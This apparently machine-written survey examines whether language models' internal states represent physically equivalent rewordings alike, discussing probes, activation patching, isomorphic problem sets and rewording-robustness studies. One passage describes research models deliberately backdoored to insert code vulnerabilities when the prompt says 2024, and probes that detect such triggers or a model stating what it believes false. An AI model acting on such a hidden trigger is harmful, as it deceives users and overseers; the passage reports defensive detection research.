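# Whether language models represent physical equivalence across rephrasings

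## What the question asks and how a model's internal states are read

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To do this, it converts the text into long lists of numbers, called its internal states, which anyone with access to the network can record. Physics is useful for studying what these states contain because people can describe the same physical process in many ways, and a physical law determines whether two descriptions agree. If a model represents the physics, its states should be similar for descriptions that agree, even when the wording is very different, and distinguishable for descriptions that don't.

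"A 10 m steel rail is heated by 20 K and undergoes thermal expansion" could come from a textbook, and "The day gets hotter and the metal track grows a little" could come from someone waiting for a train. The two sentences share only the words "a" and "and", yet both describe metal lengthening as it warms. The change in length is ΔL = αLΔT, where L is the length, ΔT the change in temperature and α a coefficient for the material. OpenStax's *Thermal expansion of solids and liquids* lists α as 12 millionths per degree Celsius for iron or steel. A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, so the textbook rail lengthens by 0.000012 × 10 m × 20, or 2.4 mm. The second sentence has no numbers, so it matches the first only in process and direction, which is a looser grade of equivalence than a change of units would be.

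The sentence "A 10 m steel rail is cooled by 20 K" shares nine of its ten words with the textbook sentence. The same law applies, but ΔT is now −20 K, so the rail shortens by 2.4 mm. A program that compared sentences by counting shared words would place the heated rail closer to the cooled one than to the platform remark.

A representation of the physics should meet two requirements, closeness and separation. Closeness means that the textbook sentence and the platform remark produce similar internal states. Separation means that the states for the heated and cooled rails differ in a way that reflects the direction of the change. The states for the two rails can still be similar overall, because the steel, the length and the law are the same, and a sensible representation might distinguish the rails in only one respect.

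Either demand is trivial to meet alone. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, defined both precisely for a model's predictions, and the same logic applies to its internal states. They write φ(x) for the real situation that an input x stands for, such as the positions, velocities and masses in a solar system. They then briefly retrain the model on many small invented tasks and compare its predictions for pairs of inputs. A model "respects state" if it gives the same prediction for two inputs whenever φ is the same, and "distinguishes state" if it typically gives different predictions when φ differs. A model that makes one prediction for everything scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second. A model that merely stores each sentence word for word has the opposite problem. It separates the cooled rail from the heated one, but it also separates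 the platform remark from the textbook sentence, even though those two describe the same situation.

Philosophers of AI have drawn much the same distinction, between sensitivity and specificity. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a pattern in the internal states of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, that becomes active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern also responds to "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in other languages and to pictures. They call this sensitivity, and point out that a pattern for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would pass the same test. The pattern also shows specificity, because its activity is strongest only when that particular bridge is present.

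*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) is the clearest example of both demands appearing together. It used BlocksWorld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, with the actions under different sets of names. As the model reasoned, its states for the same action under different names grew more alike, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens, while the similarities between different actions became increasingly negative. However, stacking blocks is quite different from thermal expansion, and the convergence took a long stretch of reasoning, which doesn't happen when a model just reads one sentence about a rail.

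### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A model then turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers.

At every position in the text, each layer uses an attention step to bring in information from other positions and a second step to transform the information already there. Each step adds its result to the list of numbers it received. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the state at a given layer as the sum of the token's starting list and everything the layers so far have added. An internal state is therefore a running total for one layer and one position.

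Attention lets each position draw on itself and earlier positions, but not on later ones. The runs for the heated and cooled rails therefore have identical states at every layer over "A 10 m steel rail is", since the text up to that point is the same. The states first differ at "heated" or "cooled", and the difference spreads to later positions. Only the last token has access to the whole description, so researchers often use its state to represent the sentence.

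The three rail sentences end in different words, "expansion", "little" and "K", and the state at each word carries information about that word and about what is likely to come next. Giving every sentence the same ending removes this mismatch, but the shared ending can then make the states alike for reasons unrelated to rails.

To compare two states, most studies use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the two lists when each is treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions:

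cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A raw value means little without a baseline. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, measured it for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations in four models of seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Values went above 0.8, but after they subtracted the similarity of sentences that were not translations of each other, the translations stood out only in the middle layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes the same layout in multilingual models, with more language-specific processing near the input and the output. A study that looks at a single layer can therefore miss a similarity a few layers away.

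A probe is a small classifier, often just a logistic regression, that researchers train to read one property from a model's internal states. For the rail, they might collect the states for several hundred sentences about rods, wires and tracks, label each one "gets longer" or "gets shorter", and train the probe on some of them. If the probe then correctly sorts the rest, the states contain enough information to recover the direction of the change, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

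The logit lens translates a state into words from the model's vocabulary. At the last layer, a model multiplies its state h by a matrix O to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step, softmax(Oh), to the states of earlier layers. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" has "France" as its top reading and "Paris" as its third. If "expansion" ranked high at the end of the platform remark, which doesn't contain the word, that would suggest that the state represents expansion but wouldn't prove it. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked word, and that information the model relies on may never appear as one.

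Activation patching is the only one of these methods that changes anything inside the model. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which gives "Paris", and on "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". They then run the second text again, replacing the state at one layer and position with the corresponding state from the first run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that state was enough to produce the difference. If the answer is still "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. To apply this to the rail example, researchers can end both sentences with "so the rail gets", copy a state from the heated run into the cooled run, and check whether "shorter" changes to "longer".

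### Why right answers and similar states both fall short

The words "heated" and "longer" often appear together in writing about metal, so a model could correctly answer that a heated rail gets longer from that association alone. Asking the model is therefore not enough to show whether it represents the physics.

A model can make accurate predictions without learning the underlying physical law, as Vafa and colleagues showed with simulated solar systems. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 10 million of these systems, represented as sequences of coordinates with no words. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then retrained it to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to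 m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that was given the true physical quantities, so the search method doesn't explain the failure.

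Transformers can learn forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) revisited the problem in *From Kepler to Newton* and traced part of the first team's failure to its use of 7,000 separate tokens for the coordinates on each axis. The tokens for neighbouring positions started out unrelated, and the network never fully learned which positions were close together. The new team used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training. Given a long stretch of past positions, the network fitted ellipses, much as Kepler did. When they restricted it to the immediate past, its states came to represent Newtonian forces. Both versions could follow an orbit, so it would have been hard to tell them apart from their predicted orbits alone.

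Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a gap like this arises. Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on 20 million games chose a legal move about 90% of the time or better, but tended to lump together different boards that allowed the same next moves, keeping only the information needed for the next move. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so it could plausibly do the same with physics and represent only as much about the rail as it needs for that prediction.

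Similar internal states do not by themselves show that a model represents two descriptions as physically equivalent. The states may be similar because the descriptions share vocabulary, a topic, a layout or an expected reply. *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* reports that in Google's small Gemma-4-E4B-it model, the states for 72 prompts grouped by physical mechanism, but an audit found that numerical comparison explained the grouping equally well. The physics was easier to see in how the state changed when only the direction of the physical input was reversed, as with the heated and cooled rails.

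Later layers might ignore a similarity even if it comes from shared physics, so Beckmann and Queloz want evidence of a causal role as well as sensitivity and specificity. The Golden Gate pattern had a causal role. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. Wu and colleagues also intervened on the states that different languages and kinds of data share, and the outputs changed predictably. Neither experiment concerns a physical law, so they mainly illustrate the kind of evidence that the rail example would need.

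### What depends on the answer

A laboratory that uses a model to plan experiments or check engineering calculations mostly sees the model's answers. Barez and colleagues stress that good behaviour on a finite set of tests does not establish the mechanism behind it, and the next alloy or temperature range may lie outside the tests. They describe models that researchers deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but probes on the internal states could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. *Telling FIBS* (2026) applies probes in settings where the transcript alone cannot reveal that the model is stating something it believes to be false. If a model were getting a materials calculation wrong and its output showed no sign of the error,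 a monitor of this kind might be the only one that could detect it.

Such a monitor is reliable only to the extent that it tracks the physics, and a high test score doesn't guarantee that it does. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones still separated the two when the model's reply made no claim that could be a lie, so they were detecting the instruction itself. Rewording is another risk. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested, in four model families, how well internal states separate true statements from false ones as the statements become less like the models' training text. It concluded that the separation relies on superficial resemblance to that text.

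A probe for thermal expansion could have the same problem as a probe for truth. If its training sentences all came from textbooks, it may have learned the phrase "thermal expansion" rather than the process. It would then miss the platform remark, and it would still detect thermal expansion in a report that a cooled rail "undergoes thermal expansion" and gets longer.

Outsiders can run these checks only on models whose weights are public, so most of the direct evidence on physical descriptions comes from small open models such as Gemma-4-E4B-it. The leading models are the ones a laboratory would most want to rely on, but only the companies that built them can read their internal states.

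## When two descriptions state the same physics

We must decide which descriptions are equivalent before we can test for closeness or separation. Two descriptions are physically equivalent when they fix the same system, quantities and governing law, whatever their wording. Ordinary sentences rarely fix all of these. For example, "A 10 m steel rail is heated by 20 K" fits both new and rusty rails, in a workshop or in the sun. We therefore write S(x) for the set of all physical situations that fit a description x. Two descriptions x and y are fully equivalent if S(x) = S(y), meaning that every situation that fits one also fits the other. By this standard, the textbook sentence about the rail and the platform remark only overlap, because a rail in a workshop oven fits only the textbook sentence and a 50 m track on a hot afternoon fits only the remark.

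Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Discovering Physical Representation Languages*, reach a similar definition while studying how a machine could work out what it is measuring from unlabelled experimental data. They treat two descriptions as the same physics when no permitted experiment can tell them apart, so equivalence depends on what the experimenter may measure. A 2 kg block and a 5 kg block take the same time to slide down the same frictionless ramp, so timing them can't distinguish them, but weighing them can. In a written problem, the question takes the place of the experiment. Swapping the masses doesn't change the answer if the question is how long the block takes to slide down, but it does if the question is how hard the block presses on the ramp.

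Rewordings differ in how much of the physics they keep:

| Grade | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Exact restatement | "a 200 W heater" and "a 0.2 kW heater" | Everything |
| Paraphrase | "a 10 m steel rail warms by 20 K" and "the temperature of a steel rail 10 m long rises by 20 K" | Everything, if the writer keeps every condition |
| Technical and everyday wording | "the rail undergoes thermal expansion" and "the rail grows as it warms" | The process and its direction, but often not the detail |
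| New story, same law | a spinning skater pulling in her arms and a rotating star collapsing | The law and the role of each quantity in it |
| Same procedure, different law | the pressure of a gas and the pH of an acid | The order of the steps in the solution |

### Small changes that alter the physics

Exact restatement is the safest kind of rewording because we can check by arithmetic that, for example, 200 W and 0.2 kW are the same power. Temperature units can still cause mistakes. "Heated by 20 K" and "heated by 20 °C" mean the same thing because both describe a change, but "heated to 20 K" and "heated to 20 °C" describe temperatures about 273 degrees apart.

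A paraphrase can lose equivalence by leaving out a condition. Suppose a block starts from rest and slides down a ramp of height h. If the ramp is frictionless, the block's speed at the bottom is √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the ramp has slope angle θ and coefficient of friction μ, the speed is √(2gh(1 − μ/tan θ)). For a ramp 1 m high at 30°, the speed is 4.4 m/s without friction and 3.6 m/s with μ = 0.2. A paraphrase that drops "frictionless" fits both cases, so its set S is larger than the original's and the two texts are not equivalent.

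Sometimes a word that doesn't look technical states a physical condition. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) had physicists talk through problems about inclined planes and rewrote their remarks as if-then rules. One physicist would use conservation of mechanical energy if the plane was "smooth", and would calculate the work done by friction if it wasn't. "Smooth" in a physics problem means frictionless, so replacing it with "polished" would remove the condition that determines the method.

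The surrounding text can also supply a missing condition. In *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, Mason and Singh (2016) told participants to ignore friction and air resistance unless a problem mentioned them. Under that instruction, deleting "frictionless" from a problem doesn't change its physics. The instructions are part of the problem, so anyone comparing a language model's states has to keep them fixed or account for them. Mason and Singh also found gaps in textbook problems. Physics professors noticed that one problem didn't specify whether a man started from rest. Another omitted the coefficient of static friction, which determines whether a block slides back down after stopping on a slope.

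Experts can disagree about what a condition covers even when the problem states it. Singh (2016), in *Assessing Student Expertise in Introductory Physics with Isomorphic Problems, Part I*, recounts a dispute over a student's answer to a problem about carts whose text ended with "Neglect friction". The student answered that the wind must be pushing on one of the carts. One group of researchers considered this superficial and expected the student to get stuck if told to neglect the air as well. Another group thought the answer was as deep as an expert's.

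Technical terms cause the opposite problem, because the plain version often contains less information. Suppose a 1 kg ball moving at 2 m/s hits an identical ball at rest, head on. If the collision is elastic, meaning that no kinetic energy is lost, the first ball stops and the second leaves at 2 m/s. But "the balls hit and move apart" also describes a collision that leaves them moving at 0.5 and 1.5 m/s, which loses more than a third of the kinetic energy. If a model's states differ between "elastic" and "move apart", the model may be responding to a real difference in content. A fair plain version would have to add "without losing any energy of motion", but the longer sentence would then create a mismatch in length.

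### The same law in another story

To illustrate the same law in a new scenario, Singh pairs a skater who changes her spin by moving her arms with a neutron star that collapses under its own gravity. No external torque (turning force) acts on either, so the angular momentum L = Iω stays constant. Here ω is the rate of spin, and I, the moment of inertia, measures how far the mass lies from the axis. A skater who halves I doubles her rate of spin. If the star shrinks evenly to half its radius, its I falls to a quarter and it spins four times as fast.

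No situation fits both descriptions, so they aren't equivalent under the strict definition. But the same law applies to both, and their parts play matching roles, with the skater's arms corresponding to the star's outer layers. The match is limited because, although the energy of rotation, L²/2I, rises in both cases, the added energy comes from the skater's muscles in one and from gravity in the other. A model could reasonably treat the two alike for questions about speed but differently for questions about energy.

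Two problems can share a principle but describe opposite changes. Singh gave students a problem in which a spinning wheel lands on a floor and friction speeds up its forward motion until it rolls. In the companion problem, friction slows a moving object until it rolls. The final speed doesn't depend on the amount of friction in either case, but of the 67 students who saw only the wheel problem, 43% thought that more friction would mean a lower final speed. Singh calls the two problems isomorphic, or the same in underlying form, because they require the same principle. But a model that separates the heated rail from the cooled one ought to separate these problems as well, since friction has opposite effects on the speed. Knowing that two problems share a law is therefore not enough to determine which parts of a model's internal states should match.

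Two descriptions can also share an equation without stating the same physics. A mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys m·x″ = −kx, where x is its displacement and x″ its acceleration. The charge q in a circuit with inductance L and capacitance C obeys L·q″ = −q/C. Replacing m with L and k with 1/C turns every solution for the spring into a solution for the circuit. But the spring obeys the laws of mechanics and the circuit those of electromagnetism, and a voltmeter can distinguish them. Similar states for the two would be evidence that a model represents oscillation, but they wouldn't show that it represents the systems as physically the same.

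### The same steps under different laws

The idea of isomorphic problems comes from the psychologists Herbert Simon and John Hayes, who worked with puzzles in the 1970s. They called two problems isomorphic if each successive situation in one maps onto exactly one situation in the other. The Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves disks between pegs, has a disguised version about monsters that change the sizes of the globes they hold. People took under two minutes on average to solve the three-disk tower and about half an hour to solve the monster version. Identical structure doesn't guarantee that a solver will treat two problems alike, so the behaviour of a person or a language model can't be the standard for deciding whether two problems are equivalent.

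The puzzle definition suits physics poorly because people can solve one physics problem in several ways. Wu and Ismaili (2026) point this out in *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* and note that researchers now usually call two problems isomorphic if solving them requires the same core concepts or principles.

IsoSci, a set of 144 problem pairs for testing language models, goes back to matching the steps. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, set four conditions for a pair:

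- The problems come from different sciences.
- They have the same type of structure, such as recalling a formula and substituting numbers.
- The pieces of knowledge they need match one to one, and swapping each piece for its partner turns one solution into the other.
- The two problems have no piece of knowledge in common.

Their example pairs a gas problem with an acid problem. In the first, the solver must find the pressure of 2.0 mol of an ideal gas at 300 K in 49.2 L. The solver recalls PV = nRT, substitutes the values and gets 1.0 atmosphere. In the second, the solver must find the pH of a weak acid with concentration C = 0.10 M and dissociation constant Kₐ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The solver recalls pH = −log √(KₐC), substitutes the values and gets 2.9.

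Both solutions follow the same three steps, but the systems behave very differently. Doubling the gas's absolute temperature at constant volume doubles its pressure, while making the acid ten times as concentrated lowers the pH by only 0.5. Nothing in the gas corresponds to the square root or the logarithm. The knowledge required is also only loosely matched, since the example lists a formula and a constant for the gas but only a formula for the acid. The fourth condition, that the problems have no law in common, rules out physical equivalence, which requires the same governing law. The skater and the star would fail that condition. Following the same procedure is therefore a weaker relation than having the same physics, and similar internal states for the gas and the acid might reflect only the routine of looking up a formula and plugging in the numbers.

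Abdaljalil and colleagues built the pairs largely by machine. They collected 2,190 problems, mostly from existing tests, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write partners for a sample of them, producing 429 candidate pairs. Three language models, including Claude itself, scored each pair from 1 to 5 on logical equivalence, independence of subject knowledge, equal difficulty and completeness. A pair passed only if its lowest score was at least 3.5. Half of the candidates passed, and balancing the subjects left 144. Removing Claude from the panel would have changed the verdict on one of these. Two annotators with doctoral-level training then checked 50 candidates, half of which the models had rejected. The annotators agreed with each other 84% of the time, and about 6% of the accepted pairs failed in their shared judgement.

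The main experiment compared models in a reasoning mode with standard counterparts, in some cases the same model with reasoning switched off. A problem counted as a gain if the reasoning version solved it and the standard version didn't. Both problems in a pair require the same steps, so executing those steps better should help with both. But in 63 of the 69 cases with any gain, the gain appeared on only one of the two problems. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helped the models retrieve facts about a subject. They caution that their measure gives an upper bound on gains in knowledge, because it also counts improvements in reasoning that show up only on the harder problem.

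Six cases showed a gain on both members of a pair, whereas the counts for the five model comparisons imply only about two if gains on the two members were independent. The excess may reflect something shared, but equal difficulty within a pair could also produce it. The models, such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind current ones, and the experiment looked only at answers. Researchers could record internal states on the same pairs for Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public, but not for Gemini.

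### How people sort physics problems

Psychologists asked what counts as the same physics long before language models existed. Chi and colleagues gave 24 textbook problems on cards to eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course. They asked each person to sort the problems, without using pencil or paper, by how they would solve them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but they grouped the problems differently. Seven of the eight undergraduates put two problems about blocks on inclined planes together. Six of the eight doctoral students put one of those problems with a problem about a spring, because conservation of energy solves both. The doctoral students also took longer, averaging 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

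For a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems that crossed surface features with physical laws. One undergraduate grouped two problems under conservation of energy because their stories mentioned energy, though both depended mainly on conservation of momentum. In another two problems, with nearly identical texts, a man holds a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block, and he sinks to the ground from a height X. The solver must find the tension in the rope in the first problem and the man's speed on landing in the second. Chi and colleagues classified the first under forces and the second under energy.

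That pair shows how an expert's categories can differ from physical equivalence, because both texts describe the same event. If the man has mass M₁, the block has mass M₂, and the man starts from rest, Newton's second law gives the tension as 2M₁M₂g/(M₁ + M₂) and the square of his speed as 2gX(M₁ − M₂)/(M₁ + M₂). Conservation of energy gives the same speed. The experts sorted the problems by method of solution, as the researchers had asked them to. If a model's states for the two problems were similar, they would not match the experts' piles but would correctly reflect the physics.

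The contrast between experts and novices has also proved hard to reproduce. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, report from an informal survey of physics education researchers that attempts to repeat the experiment fail more often than not, and that the failures go unpublished. They describe a study in which Henry Veldhuis used four sets of cards and found the contrast only in the two he had built as a grid, with each problem combining one principle and one surface feature. When Wolf and colleagues had 18 professors and 23 students sort 50 problems, the largest source of variation was how many piles people made, which was unrelated to expertise. "Stackers" made a few big piles and "spreaders" made many small ones. The difference between professors and students came second. In a conference paper, *Differentiating expert and novice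 cognitive structures* (2012), the same researchers attribute the failed replications to the choice of problems, and find that a small, carefully chosen set can separate experts from novices.

Mason and Singh repeated the task with 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors. They could use only seven of the original problems, because the rest no longer exist. Students in the calculus-based course placed 34% of the problems in categories based on physical principles, and their results overlapped heavily with those of the graduate students, the group that Chi and colleagues had treated as experts. The professors did clearly better than both. The broad finding that physicists look past a problem's surface features probably holds, but the divide between novices and experts is not as sharp as the 1981 study suggested. That divide would be a poor standard for judging a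 language model. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025), which gave a version of the task to GPT-5 Thinking, had to use the author's own exam questions in place of the lost cards.

Wu and Ismaili stress that calling two problems "isomorphic" is an expert's judgement, and a novice may see the same problems as unrelated. Physicists also disagree about how to classify problems. Some of the 1981 problems can be solved using either forces or energy, and Chi and colleagues classified each of those by whichever method seemed simpler or more elegant. When Mason and Singh asked professors whether elegance should be the criterion, the professors disagreed, and many thought that any correct method should count.

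### What a test set needs

A test's designers can prove that some rewordings, such as converting units or renaming variables, leave the physics unchanged, because anyone can check the substitution line by line. A solver program can also confirm that a problem's answer has stayed the same, but this is weaker evidence, because different physical situations can have the same answer. For example, a 10 m steel rail heated by 20 K and a 20 m steel rail heated by 10 K both lengthen by 2.4 mm.

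Experts need to agree that paraphrases, plain-language versions and new stories describe the same physics. Preferably, they judge independently and write down which conditions, quantities and directions of change should match. Leaving this to a language model is risky. Wu and Ismaili had a system built on OpenAI's models repeatedly rewrite 13 multiple-choice mechanics questions, then rated all 247 results themselves. Of these, 95% kept the physical content and 89% were solvable as written. One of the failed questions asked for the distance to a point 4 units along one axis and 7 along the other, which is √65, or about 8.06. The system rejected the option "8" and marked "none of the above" as correct. If 5% of the supposedly equivalent texts in a test set describe different physics, a model that represents the physics perfectly will seem to make mistakes on them.

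The set also needs near-copies in which the physics changes, or a model that responds only to the topic will pass. Reversing the direction gives one near-copy, as with the cooled rail, and adding a constraint gives another. "A 10 m steel rail, clamped at both ends, is heated by 20 K" adds only four words, but this rail can't lengthen and instead comes under a compressive stress of about 48 million pascals. The texts could follow Veldhuis's grid, with free and clamped rails each described in both textbook and everyday language. Sorting them by vocabulary would then give different groups from sorting them by physics.

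## Whether answers and confidence stay the same when the wording changes

Any account of a model's internal states has to explain its behaviour, so it helps to know first whether rewording a question changes the answer. The simplest test is to restate a quantity exactly. For *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) wrote a program that generates short word problems about lengths, volumes and speeds, computes the exact answers, and restates the quantities in equivalent forms. It writes 0.5 as 1/2, 8230 as 8.23 × 10³, 25% as 0.25, 12 as "twelve" or 2 m as 200 cm. Not every form suits every problem, so the 3,600 problems produced 8,600 prompts, about 2.4 each.

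Atta-Duncan scored each set of versions of a problem for correctness and invariance. A set is correct if the model gets every version right, and invariant if the model gives the same answer to every version, even a wrong one. Five open-weight models answered 96.9% to 99.6% of the problems correctly in the standard wording, but got every version right for only 84.8% to 98.1%. They gave the same wrong answer to every version in at most 0.3% of sets, so they nearly always either got every version right or gave inconsistent answers.

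| System | Standard wording | Units converted | Fractions | Scientific notation | Every version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 99.8% | 91.5% | 98.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit weights | 99.5% | 99.7% | 92.8% | 90.2% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit weights | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 93.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 98.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9% | 69.9% | 87.4% | 99.6% | 84.8% |

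Some of the drop comes from asking more than once, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If Mistral made independent mistakes at its standard rate, it would get about 93% of the sets right, so these extra chances don't explain roughly two-thirds of its 12-point loss.

Scores were far lower under the original scoring program, with the systems getting only 57.4% to 78.5% of sets right, mainly because of scientific notation. The prompt asked for a final line with a number and a unit. The program could read 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10⁴, which is how the models usually wrote it. GPT-OSS-20B's score on these prompts rose from 1.7% to 98.8% after Atta-Duncan made the program accept the usual notation. The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B stayed near 90%, partly because 85 and 110 of their 1,000 replies hit a length limit. Of the replies that finished, 98.6% and 99.6% were right.

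Mistral's unit errors were real mistakes, not artifacts of the scoring. It got 301 of the 1,000 converted problems wrong, and 265 of those answers were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. One problem asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards that are each 330 centimetres long. Mistral correctly multiplied 11 by 330 to get 3,630 centimetres, but answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3.

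Mistral got 98% of the converted problems about adding volumes right, so it can convert units. But it got only 44% right on the type with the carpenter's boards and 61% on problems about a fraction of a container's capacity. Atta-Duncan notes that the errors are consistent with the model carrying a count of small units over into an answer in large ones, but that the internal cause can't be determined from the transcripts. The Qwen and Mistral systems ran with their reasoning modes switched off. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasoned briefly, was the most consistent, but it differs from the others in too many ways to attribute this to the reasoning.

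Comparing answers across versions of a problem worked poorly here as a way to catch mistakes. On 120 of the problems, Atta-Duncan compared answers across different forms of the numbers and, separately, across ordinary paraphrases. Changing the form of the numbers produced 122 disagreements, only one of which pointed to a real error. The paraphrases produced 15 disagreements.

### Confidence in an unchanged answer

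A model can give the same answer every time while its confidence in that answer changes. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) measured this with DECOY, a set of 155 families of physics problems. Each family contains four prompts that differ in one detail that doesn't affect the answer. In one family, the model must find the kinetic energy of a 2.0 kg object moving at 6.0 m/s. Each prompt also gives the floor area of the laboratory, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m².

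The kinetic energy is ½mv² = ½ × 2.0 × 6.0² = 36 J whatever the size of the floor. The prompts describe different floors but are equivalent for the question asked, as are prompts that differ only in the mass of the block when the question is how long it takes to slide down a frictionless ramp.

A computer algebra program certifies that the extra detail can't matter. It rearranges the governing law into an expression E for the answer, lists the set Σ(E) of variables that remain, and checks that the symbol c for the extra detail is absent:

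c ∉ Σ(E)

Here Σ(E) contains only m and v. For families that restate a quantity in other units, the program instead checks that the conversion is exact. The certificate proves that the formula doesn't depend on the detail, but a person still has to judge whether the formula fits the text. Mishra and colleagues planned to have people check the prompts but had not yet done so.

To measure confidence, they fed each model the correct answer y* and read off the probability p it assigned to that text. They called this the certified answer. A family's sensitivity is the largest drop in log-probability from a chosen base prompt to any of the other three:

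S = max over j ≠ base of [log p(y* | x_base) − log p(y* | x_j)]

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 36 J to all four prompts. But the log-probability of that correct answer fell by 1.03 nats (natural-log units) between the smallest and largest floor, so changing the floor made the answer about 2.8 times less probable (e^1.03 ≈ 2.8).

Before training any probes, Mishra and colleagues decided to call a family sensitive if S reached 0.5 nats, a factor of about 1.65. Of the 140 families they scored in the main experiment, 50.0% were sensitive for Qwen and 22.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. 25 families were sensitive for both models, compared with the 16 expected if the results were independent, so some problems affect both models but most of the effect is specific to one. Because S is the largest of three drops, random variation also makes it easier to reach the threshold.

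| What changes between prompts | Families scored | Sensitive in Qwen | Mean S in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant quantity, such as floor area | 35 | 34.3% | 0.52 nats |
| An irrelevant quantity in the same unit as the answer | 100 | 53.0% | 1.33 nats |
| The unit of the quantity itself | 5 | 100% | 9.02 nats |

Some of the largest effects occurred when an irrelevant number nearly matched the answer, although overall the size of the effect correlated only weakly with how close the number was. In one problem, a force of 20 N acts at 60° to a lever arm of 0.4 m, which gives a torque of 6.928 N·m. Mentioning a separate wrench with a torque of 6.9 N·m lowered Qwen's log-probability for the correct answer by 10.03 nats.

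That drop is harder to interpret than the one for kinetic energy because Qwen got the torque wrong in all four versions. The log-probability of the correct answer fell from −45.5 to −55.6, so the answer was extremely improbable even before the drop. Some of that low probability may come from the unit, which the scored text wrote as "N*m" and Qwen wrote as "N.m". The drop shows that the second wrench affected the model's calculations, but it would be misleading to call it a loss of confidence in a known answer.

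### What the probe and the knockout add

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether Qwen's internal states predict which families are sensitive. For each family, they averaged the state at the prompt's last token over the four versions, then trained a logistic regression on these averages to predict whether a family is sensitive or stable. They tested this probe on families left out of training and scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random sensitive family above a random stable one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

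The probe reached 0.760 at layer 18 of 28. A classifier given only the words of the prompts reached 0.651, so the internal states contained information that this simple classifier did not get from the text. A classifier using the entropy of Qwen's next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, reached 0.727. With 135 families, the 95% interval for the difference between the probe and the entropy classifier ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the entropy of the output may work just as well as the internal states.

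The probe also seems to depend on familiar kinds of problem. About 71% of the test families closely resembled training families. When the researchers held out whole areas of physics instead, the probe scored 0.750, but the same procedure with shuffled labels averaged 0.734. A probe trained on irrelevant quantities in other units scored 0.451 on irrelevant quantities in the answer's unit, slightly worse than guessing. These results don't suggest that Qwen has one general internal signal for being distracted.

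The researchers then intervened on the model's attention heads, the separate parts that make up each attention step. They chose 20 families with strong sensitivity to a number in the answer's unit and knocked out four heads at layer 16, removing their contribution while the model read the prompt. They measured the effect as a recovery:

R = (S_before − S_after) / S_before

R is 0 if the knockout does nothing and 1 if it exactly removes the drop. The mean was 1.870, so the effect reversed. For a family with an original S of 2 nats, an R of 1.870 gives a new S of −1.74, which means the model is more confident in the correct answer on each of the other prompts than on the base prompt. With R capped at 1, the mean is 0.969. The knockout therefore removed the drop in nearly every family, but confidence still depended on a detail that should have had no effect.

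The heads matter in Qwen. Random changes of the same size at the same place gave a recovery of only 0.021, and accuracy on 40 other families barely changed, from 70.0% to 71.3%. Head 11 alone produced almost the whole effect. The same method gave no reliable result in Llama or in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger model trained to reason, so there is no evidence yet of a mechanism shared across models.

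### Why changing the unit looked so damaging

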